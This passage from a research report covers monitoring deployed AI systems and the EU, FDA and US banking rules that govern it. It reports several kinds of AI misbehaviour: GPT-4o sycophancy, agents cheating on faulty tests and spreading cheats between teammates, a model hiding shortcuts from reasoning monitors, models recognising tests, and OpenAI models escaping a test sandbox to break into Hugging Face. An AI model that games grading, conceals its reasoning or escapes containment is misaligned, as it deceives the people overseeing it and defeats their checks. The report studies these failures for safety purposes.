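Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that models do not collapse if developers keep the original data and add the generated data to it. A calculation for a common feature, such as a spelling that half of all documents use, shows why. A first model trained on 1,000 documents estimates that share with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. If each later model learns only from 1,000 documents written by its predecessor, the errors accumulate, and the standard error reaches about 7 points by the twentieth model. If the developer keeps all earlier documents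 and adds 1,000 each time, the standard error never exceeds about 2 points, because each new batch is a smaller share of the total.

Both results can be right because they assume different training data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call model collapse a hypothetical scenario. They also describe a proof by Bertrand and colleagues that a model retrained on generated data stabilizes if that data makes up a small enough share of the training set.

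It is still unclear in 2026 which assumption is closer to real training. Developers can keep the text they collected before language models became common, so model-written text is unlikely to replace it completely. But they need text about recent events, and often cannot tell which of it a model wrote. Old data can't correct a model's mistakes about those events. A developer can test its own case by training two small models, one with the suspect text and one without, and comparing them on recent documents that it knows people wrote, including some on rare subjects.

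## Measuring language models and agents in use

A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but it gets no similar record of whether its chatbot answered well. If a customer who has missed two payments asks the chatbot what to do, many answers would be acceptable, and reviewers will disagree about some of the others. The bank has to define a harmful answer before it can measure how often the chatbot gives one, and the measured rate will depend on that definition.

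OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. Rules like these do not settle whose harm counts. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a conversation in which ChatGPT repeatedly helped a user who wanted to make a girl cry. The user grew anxious and upset, but the rule that ChatGPT broke protects the girl, who was not part of the conversation.

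### Replies, conversations and whole tasks

The bank also has to choose what to count. Reviewers can judge a single reply, a whole conversation or a long task that an agent works through. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to complete a task in many steps. The more reviewers see, the more kinds of failure they can find, as Sheahan's examples show:

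| What reviewers see | A failure they can find | A failure they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| One reply | ChatGPT encourages negativity towards another person | It asks the same needless question at the end of eight replies in a row |
| One conversation, up to the last answer | It promises to work in the background, then admits hours later that it can't | It writes a spreadsheet macro that deletes the user's data when the user runs it |
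| The conversation and what the user did next | The deleted data | Harm to other people, or harm that takes months to appear |

The macro's fault came to light only because the user ran it, lost the data and came back to complain.

A rate measured for one unit, such as a step, can't be converted into a rate for another, such as a task. Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake in 1 of every 1,000 steps and each task takes 500 steps. If the mistakes all fall in a few tasks that go wrong at every step, only 0.1% of tasks contain one. If each mistake falls in a different task, half of all tasks do. An operator that wants to know the rate per task therefore has to review whole tasks.

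OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model the company had trained for long-running work failed in new ways during limited internal use, and that its existing pre-release tests had not captured these failures. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and began to monitor whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

The system also keeps changing. OpenAI made five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year, and operators can add or change an agent's tools at any time. Users' requests change too, so a rise in harmful answers could come from the model, its tools or the requests.

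### Reviewing use while protecting privacy

Developers need to know what happens in real conversations, but users don't expect strangers to read them. Anthropic described one compromise in *Clio* (2024), a system that summarises millions of conversations so that staff don't have to read them. A language model describes aspects of each conversation, such as the user's request, and leaves out personal details. The system groups similar descriptions and discards groups with few conversations or users. Another model then scores each group's summary for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) reports that private information can still leak through these stages.

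Discarding small groups also hides rare harms. If the minimum is 50 conversations and 30 customers get the same dangerous advice, the advice won't appear in any summary. A system like Clio is therefore better at showing new kinds of use than at finding rare failures.

At OpenAI, Sheahan looked for failures by studying how users reacted. AI judges searched past conversations, from users whose settings allowed it, for ones in which the user's mood got worse. The judges then assessed whether ChatGPT had done anything to cause this, and grouped the problems they found. Conversations in which the mood got worse were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec.

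That makes the search efficient but incomplete. Suppose that users' moods get worse in 10% of conversations, and that 2% of those conversations contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. Only 200 of every 1,100 violations would be in the conversations that the judges examine. The search would also tend to miss flattery, because people usually enjoy it. An operator that wants to estimate the rate of violations still needs a random sample and the earlier section's corrections for judges' errors.

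More capable models were better judges. On a test set labeled by human experts, GPT-5 found more of the real problems and estimated their severity more accurately than OpenAI's older o1 and o3 models. The judges also reproduced known differences between models without being told what to look for. For example, they found that GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o but wrote less colloquially.

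### Forecasting a new model's behaviour from old conversations

Past conversations can also help a developer estimate how a new model will behave before its release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested such a method at OpenAI:

1. Choose random user messages from recent conversations with the current model, and keep everything that came before each one.
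2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have a grader model measure how often each listed kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the results.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, it tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about tool use. OpenAI's older tests use prompts that have made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the study's new method could be compared with these tests and the true rate of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the new method predicted the direction of the change 12 times and the older tests 7 times.

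The forecasts did less well against a simple baseline that assumed every rate would stay the same. They were more accurate than the baseline for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but not on average, partly because many rates had barely changed. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded). Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2.

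This method estimates "learning" in the equation from the second section but leaves out "steering", the part that comes from the new model changing its own data. To see how much the change in conversations mattered, Williams and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. They concluded that with a perfect simulation of the model's tools and surroundings, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Between these two releases, the imperfect simulation therefore caused more of the worst errors than changes in what users wrote. But the method replays only one reply at a time, so it reveals little about how a user and a model affect each other over a long exchange.

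Privacy limits what the forecasts cover. OpenAI removed identifying details automatically, published only aggregate results and used only conversations from people who let the company use their data. Williams and colleagues also left out temporary chats, business accounts, software that other companies build on OpenAI's models, and conversations with file attachments. The data contain no outcomes for the excluded conversations, just as a lender has no repayment records for applicants it refused, and the risk in those conversations could be quite different.

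Outsiders don't have access to such records. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) considers public collections of conversations as a substitute. In the tests by Williams and colleagues, forecasts from one such collection, WildChat, were weaker but still informative.

### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

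OpenAI adjusts its models with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

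To see how that can happen, suppose the primary signal scores a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' approval scores the frank reply 0.6 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Weight on users' approval | Frank reply | Flattering reply | Reply that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.66 | Frank |
| 35% | 0.73 | 0.705 | Frank |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 | Flattering |

If two changes each add 15 percentage points to the weight on approval, the frank reply stays ahead after either change alone but falls behind after both. A developer that tests each change separately would miss this reversal.

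Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and compared their reactions with those of other users. But these comparisons relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which OpenAI had also used to train the update, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well.

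Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Going back made sense here because the trouble had started with the update and the old version had been in use a few days before.

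OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It said it would block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality even if the metrics were good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. It called its explanation of the causes an early assessment and gave no rates of sycophantic replies before and after the update. The account shows which checks failed, but not how much the thumbs-up signal contributed to the sycophancy.

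### When training rewards the indicator

An indicator such as user approval can be informative until a developer trains a model to improve it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains this in two steps. First, any score omits or misjudges part of the goal. For example, software tests check only some of what a program should do. Second, training favours whatever scores well, including outputs that score higher than they should, so mistakes that used to be rare can become common.

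This can happen even without training, if a developer keeps only the outputs with the highest scores. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are bad, but the grader mistakenly gives them top marks, which no other answer gets. If the developer picks one answer at random, the chance of getting one of these is 1%. If the developer generates 10 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance is about 10%. With 100 answers it is 63%, although neither the model nor the grader has changed.

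Google saw the effect in a model's written reasoning, the notes it writes before it answers, which developers read to look for cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

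Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Features of the model's solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common during the run. If cheating itself rose by that much, 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, would have become 126, 46 of them unmentioned. Anyone who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a similar run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused it to leave more of them unmentioned.

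The run was small and Google did not use it for any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. The result is still a good reason to keep at least one indicator out of training. Sheahan does this with users' moods, using them to look for problems but not training the model to improve them. Even then, a developer that keeps choosing the version that scores best on that indicator is selecting for it, as in the example of the 100 answers, and should check the indicator against human review from time to time.

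### Feedback within a single task

An agent can start to exploit a score during a task, without any retraining, through a feedback loop in which the result of each step, such as a test score, shapes its next output. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking. *COBALT* (2026) credits the idea partly to work by Pan and colleagues in 2024.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that an agent writing social media posts might make them more and more toxic if it sees how much attention each one gets. A reviewer who read only the first post would find nothing wrong.

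*COBALT* tested the effect on programming tasks by giving models feedback from incorrect tests. Even the latest models often abandoned correct programs that these tests had wrongly failed. Training on examples with incorrect feedback reduced this behaviour but did not end it.

The problem can grow with the length of the task. *SpecBench* (2026) tested agents that tried to improve programs over many steps, and compared their success on the score they could pursue with their success on the real task. The gap was 26.4% after 10 steps and 57.8% after 100. Early steps seem to have captured most of the real improvements, while later ones increasingly raised the score alone. Asking agents to criticise their own work helped on one set of tasks, and only under certain settings.

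An operator that tests an agent on short tasks can't assume that the rate it measures will hold for long ones. It should measure risk at the task lengths it expects in use and report the rate for each length.

### Feedback between agents

Agents that work in teams read one another's output, which creates another route for feedback. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this route in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Agents had instructions not to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by returning the wrong answer that the test required.

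Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file that listed each teammate's code from the previous round and labelled it as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents in these teams had seen whatever their teammates wrote, so a problem that was easy to cheat on could have raised both figures. To rule this out, Vaid planted the same cheat in the file and changed only its label. In one experiment, 96% of agents cheated when the label was "accepted". The share fell to 68% with one extra line about an audit that had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater.

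Agents also cheated without an example to copy. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a statement in their instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Thirty of 68 agents working alone cheated when their instructions included that statement, compared with 4 of 68 team agents whose instructions did not.

Catching cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too, possibly because even a cheat labelled "rejected" shows other agents a method that works on the faulty test. A warning from an honest agent worked much better before the system had accepted the earlier cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it.

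Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first of two problems, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

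The effect of seeing an accepted cheat also depends on the model. Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. The other OpenAI models and two small open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may change with the setting. All of the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. How often such a cheat arises in ordinary use is unknown.

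### Why one agent's risk need not hold for many

A rough calculation with Vaid's figures shows how misleading a test of single agents can be. Assume that each agent independently has a 7% chance of cheating in the first round, that the system accepts every cheat, and that every agent reads the shared file. In the second round, agents cheat 94% of the time if the file contains a cheat and 4% of the time if it doesn't.

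| Team size | Chance of at least one cheat in round one | Expected share who cheat in round two |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 27% |
| 16 | 69% | 66% |
| 64 | 99% | 93% |

The model is the same in every row, but a larger team is more likely to include an agent that cheats, and the cheat then reaches every other agent through the shared file. In the first section's terms, the agents change the distribution of their own inputs by writing to that file.

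Agents on the same team also tend to fail together, which makes averages less reliable. Suppose an operator reviews 1,600 agents in 100 teams of 16, and the correlation between teammates' results is 0.5. The average is then only about as precise as one from 190 independent agents. The operator should count each team, rather than each agent, as one case, test whole teams before release, and record which outputs each agent read. Without that record, the operator can't tell one failure that spread from many separate ones.

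Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. The number of bad outputs that a system accepts and shares is a useful leading indicator for operators, because each one can affect every agent that reads it.

### When models recognise tests

Using tests to predict how a model will behave in real use assumes that it behaves the same way in both. That assumption is weaker if the model can tell that it is being tested. OpenAI researchers report that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

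Suppose a model answers 3,000 test prompts without any harmful behaviour. The bound from the earlier section implies that at most about 0.1% of its answers to similar prompts are harmful. If the model recognised 90% of the prompts as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 300 are evidence about real use, and the bound rises to 1%. Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse than it would in real use, if it treats the test as a game in which nothing is at stake.

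Models are less likely to recognise a test when its prompts come from real conversations. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, models given such prompts showed signs of thinking they were being tested about as rarely as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests. But rare, dangerous situations seldom appear in a random sample of conversations, so developers still need artificial tests for those. They can report how often the model seemed to recognise each test, though a model may recognise a test without revealing it in what it writes.

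Tests can also miss serious problems. After cybersecurity incidents in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not indicated misalignment as severe as it later found. It added tests for the behaviour, including a security exercise with no permitted solution. These tests help assess the next model, but Anthropic could add them only after someone had noticed the behaviour in use.

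### Systems that keep learning after release

Most of today's language models don't learn from conversations as they happen. Developers train a model, fix its weights (parameters), test it and release it. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if the weights kept changing in use. A test would then describe the model only as it was when tested. In January 2026, Oxford AIGI judged that the most advanced models did not yet learn this way at scale.

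One of its examples is a programming assistant that learns from whether users are satisfied. When the assistant refuses a risky request, some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. Over thousands of conversations, the assistant may learn that giving in usually pleases people, and refuse less often. The original test of its refusals would then be out of date, even though nobody had attacked the assistant.

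An operator can easily miss a slow change like this by comparing each version only with the one before. Suppose the assistant refuses 95% of a fixed set of 1,000 dangerous requests at release, and the rate falls by 0.2 percentage points a week. Chance can move the measured rate by a point from one week to the next, so no weekly comparison would look alarming. But after 26 weeks the assistant refuses only 89.8% of the requests, and it complies with about twice as many as at release. The operator should compare every version with the version that was originally tested.

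Oxford AIGI suggests limiting how far a system may move from its tested state before it must be retested. It also suggests keeping detailed logs of what the system has learned, and separating the parts of a model that produce safe behaviour from the parts that keep learning. None of these ideas is fully developed. A system that learns from every interaction may also learn from frequent tests, so the operator would have to keep the test conversations out of its training data.

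Stored memory is easier to handle than changes to the weights, because an operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. Memory can still change behaviour, and OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made it more sycophantic. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem in the same conversation, starting with an empty file. Of these agents, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated. An operator can run a similar check by giving the same test prompts to a system with its accumulated memory and to a copy without it.

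## Legal duties, roles and records

An operator can voluntarily run all of the checks described so far. The law requires only some of them, and it sometimes puts the duty on a company that doesn't have the data.

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, calls the company that puts a system on the market the "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer". Most of the Act's monitoring duties apply to high-risk systems, such as models that score loan applicants, tools that rank job candidates and many medical devices.

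### Monitoring and incident reports under the EU AI Act

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life. The provider must follow a written plan, and the data must show whether the system still meets the Act's requirements on, for example, accuracy, robustness and risk management. The article doesn't prescribe a measure, alarm level or statistical test. The European Commission was due to issue a mandatory template for the plan. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, replaced that template with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2, 2027.

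Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, have competent people oversee the system, monitor its operation and pass relevant information to the provider. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents. A recital to the Act lists what counts: death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement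 or a disruption of critical infrastructure.

A statistical alarm may not count as an incident under the Act. In the earlier radiotherapy example, 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months, but each death looks like an ordinary death from cancer. The Act counts harm that a system causes indirectly, for instance through a doctor's decision, so these deaths could count as incidents. But without a comparison group, the provider may never find enough evidence of a causal link to know that it has something to report, so measuring less can leave a company with fewer reports to make.

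Makers of medical devices report most incidents under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, and use Article 73 of the AI Act only for breaches of fundamental rights. Article 88 of the Medical Device Regulation is closer to the tests in earlier sections. It requires manufacturers to report any statistically significant increase in less serious incidents that could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks, and to specify in advance how they will detect such an increase.

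The European Commission opened a consultation on how Article 73 of the AI Act should work (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). According to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the draft requires extra reports under the Act in financial services only for incidents that involve fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan approvals. If defaults at a bank rose from 10% to 25% without a breach of fundamental rights, the bank would not have to report the increase under Article 73.

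### Which duties already apply

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55) | The model's provider | August 2, 2025 (August 2, 2027 for models already on the market) |
| Monitor a high-risk system in use (Article 72) | Provider | August 2, 2026 |
| Report serious incidents involving a high-risk system (Article 73) | Provider | August 2, 2026 |
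| Make a high-risk system robust, including against feedback loops (Article 15) | Provider | December 2, 2027 (August 2, 2028 for products such as medical devices) |
| Monitor use, keep logs and inform the provider (Article 26) | Deployer | The same dates as Article 15 |

The 2026 amendments postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and those that set out most of the related duties. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, shows that the amendments kept the Act's general start date of August 2, 2026. Articles 72 and 73 follow that date. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists both as applying since then to AI in regulated products.

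The two articles may have little effect before December 2027. The rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply yet. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before those rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exemption covers monitoring and incident reports too. Deployers, who see most of the outcomes, have no duty under the Act to pass them on until Article 26 applies.

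The exemption depends on the system's design, not its effects. A lending model that never changes could stay exempt indefinitely, even if it drives away the safest borrowers and its error rate doubles. Retraining the model might count as a significant change and make every duty apply at once, which gives the provider a reason to delay an update that borrowers need. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not they change.

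### Whether the Act covers feedback from a fixed model

Article 15(4), as reproduced online in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires providers to design high-risk systems "that continue to learn" after release so as to eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Providers must also take measures against any loops that remain.

Read literally, the clause does not apply to the radiotherapy model, because the model does not learn after release. The clause also concerns outputs that affect later inputs, whereas this model's predictions change patients' survival.

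It is less clear whether the clause covers a model that its provider retrains once a year. The provider could argue that each version is a separate, fixed model. A regulator could reply that the product as a whole keeps learning from data that its own outputs have altered. The regulator's reading seems closer to the purpose of the clause, because the same feedback loop exists whether the model learns nightly or yearly.

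Article 15(4) begins with a broader duty that covers fixed models too. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those that arise from its interaction with people. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) interpret robustness as resilience against disruptions to performance. On that reading, the duty would cover a lending model that loses accuracy because applicants learn to game it, but probably not the radiotherapy model, whose measured accuracy goes up.

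The Act's general duties fill part of this gap. Article 9 requires providers to manage foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to use monitoring data to do so. A model that leads doctors to withhold a useful treatment poses such a risk even if the model never changes. But Article 9 doesn't require providers to look for feedback, so a provider that tracks only accuracy could miss the harm and believe it has complied.

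### Incidents involving general-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, have a separate reporting duty. Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires them to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". They report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

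In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI models escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the public and to the AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the incident reportable under the Act but warns that future ones may not be. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) reports that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

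### Pre-approved changes to medical AI in the United States

A company that sells a medical device in the United States may need new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before significantly changing it. A predetermined change control plan lets the company get permission for specified changes in advance. The FDA's current guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (final version, August 2025).

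Such a plan has three parts: the planned changes; the method for developing, validating and introducing them; and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The company can then make those changes without a new application for each one. Some changes still require a new submission, and the guidance has a flowchart for deciding which (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

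A plan can allow a harmful update if its test relies on outcomes that the model has already changed. Suppose a plan allows yearly retraining as long as predicted and actual complication rates differ by no more than two percentage points on the latest records. The retrained hospital model from the earlier section would pass because it matches the 24% rate in those records. But treatment kept the rate that low, and using the retrained model would end that treatment. To prevent this, the plan should require the company to test each update against the patients' estimated risk without treatment.

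Change plans also don't cover an unchanged model whose performance gets worse. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect and respond to drift, but this request creates no duties. The older reporting rules cover harm and dangerous malfunctions. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that a device may have caused or contributed to, and hospitals have 10 working days to report a death. A gradual rise in a model's error rate might not lead to a report under either rule.

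### Model risk in US banking

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve issued US banks its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaces a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the same guidance. It covers how banks develop, validate, monitor and govern models, including how they analyze model outcomes.

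The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that its guidance sets no enforceable standards and that regulators will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models.

The guidance would apply to the lending model at the bank in the earlier examples, but not to its chatbot. The regulators left out generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and said they would soon ask for information about how banks use these models. Until the regulators set out what they expect, the bank has to decide for itself how to measure the chatbot, whose outcomes are harder to define than the lending model's.

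### What the developer and the user organisation can see

The developer knows how it trained the model, what changed in each version and which organisations use it. An organisation using the model knows which threshold it set, what its staff did with each output and, in many cases, what happened next. Neither can see some outcomes. For example, a patient may go to a different hospital with a complication, and an applicant who was refused a loan may get one from another lender and repay it.

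Pooling data can speed up detection. Suppose 20 hospitals use the same model to read scans and each has a specialist check 20 readings a month. The betting test from the earlier section needs about 330 checked scans to detect a rise in the error rate from 15% to 20%. A single hospital would need more than 16 months to collect them, but all 20 together would need less than a month. But if only one hospital's error rate rose, even to 25%, the pooled rate would rise only to 15.5%. That hospital's own test would detect the rise in four or five months. The developer should therefore test the pooled data while each hospital tests its own.

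The law does little to set up such an exchange. The amended Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies the model inside it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Hospitals that use the finished product are not part of that agreement. A hospital's contract with the provider should therefore state which outcomes the hospital will send, how often, and how much notice the provider will give before changing the model.

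The recital on monitoring exempts sensitive operational data held by law enforcement authorities, so the developer of a police system may have no access to the records that would reveal a feedback loop. The police force would then have to look for the loop itself or let an independent auditor do so.

Each organisation also needs to divide responsibilities internally. The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most capable models distinguishes four: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses them. At the bank, a committee of the board could oversee risk, the head of credit risk could own it, a separate team could run the monitoring, and auditors could check that the arrangement works. Under the code, companies should also give these people enough staff, money,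 information and computing power. The roles should be separate because a manager whose bonus depends on lending volume has a reason to dismiss a warning.

### A record that lets an outsider reconstruct an alarm

An outside auditor should be able to start from the stored data, repeat the test and get the same alarm. For the hospital that checks scans, the record might look like this:

| What to record | Example | Who usually has it |
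|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Version 3.2, in use since March 4, with a threshold of 30% | Developer and hospital |
| Data source | Random sample of 100 scans a week, with a list of every scan drawn | Hospital |
| Output and action taken | Model reported no tumour; the doctor saw the output and ordered no biopsy | Hospital |
| Outcome | Specialist found a tumour on June 2, without seeing the model's output | Hospital |
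| Test | Error limit of 15%, multipliers of 5/3 and 15/17, alarm at 20, all fixed on February 1 | Whoever runs the monitoring |
| Decision | Alarm on June 9; head of radiology restricted use on June 10, with reasons | Hospital |

Small omissions from the records can make the alarm impossible to check. Suppose the hospital drew 110 scans but recorded only 100 readings, 25 of which were errors. The betting test gives a stake of 29.5, above the alarm level of 20. If the ten missing readings were all correct, the stake would be 8.4. The auditor can notice that readings are missing only if the hospital kept the list of scans it drew.

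The model version matters for a similar reason. If 8 of the first 50 readings and 17 of the next 50 were wrong, the auditor would want to know whether the hospital installed an update in between. The action column helps the auditor tell a failing model from a successful treatment, since either can produce the same low complication rate.

The Act requires providers and deployers to keep automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for some outcomes. An employer might judge a hiring model by whether recruits are still in their jobs after a year. If it kept the logs for only six months, it would delete the predictions before it learned the outcomes. Some other laws set longer periods. US lenders generally have to keep consumer credit applications, including refused ones, for 25 months after notifying the applicant, which gives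 them time to compare refused applicants with those whose loans have a repayment record.

### Evidence on practice

There is little evidence on how well organisations monitor their AI systems. In *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), a physician describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. None reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight, although nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing. The review proposed a six-point checklist that covers a system from design to maintenance.

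The article doesn't name the review's authors or journal, so readers cannot check how they chose the studies. It also concludes that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent", which goes further than the finding. A study can leave out a mechanism that the hospital has, and a hospital's data team can monitor a model without giving clinicians a formal role. Even if the 12 studies were a random sample, by the 95% bound from the earlier section on finding no harm, up to 22% of all such studies could describe a mechanism.

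The results of a larger survey were less bleak. Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that about 65% of US hospitals used predictive models in 2023. Of those, 61% had evaluated models for accuracy with their own data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias. These figures don't show how many hospitals kept checking after the first evaluation, which was the subject of the review.

Regulators have been slow as well. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written in the summer of 2026, found that only a limited number of EU countries had notified the Commission of their official contact points for the Act. The Commission had not yet published its final guidance on serious incidents, originally due in August 2025.

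### How strict the duties should be

The EU postponed many of its rules largely because of cost. According to its amending regulation, late technical standards and slow national preparations made the burden heavier than expected. Companies would have had to pay for compliance before they knew exactly what it required. The EU also argues in the regulation that without a mandatory template, each provider can design monitoring that suits its own organisation. US bank regulators likewise note that a practice that works at one bank may be ineffective at another.

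Checking AI results is hardest for small organisations. If a specialist takes five minutes to check each scan, 100 scans a week take more than eight hours, and a hospital may use dozens of models. A rule that required these checks for every model could lead small hospitals to give up useful ones.

Privacy is another reason to limit records, because a complete record links a person to a prediction, a decision and an outcome. The amended Act allows organisations to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias when no other data will do. But they may not share data used this way with other parties, and must delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. A hospital could send its developer error rates for each ethnic group, but not the patients' ethnicity. An auditor two years later might be unable to repeat the analysis because the data had been deleted.

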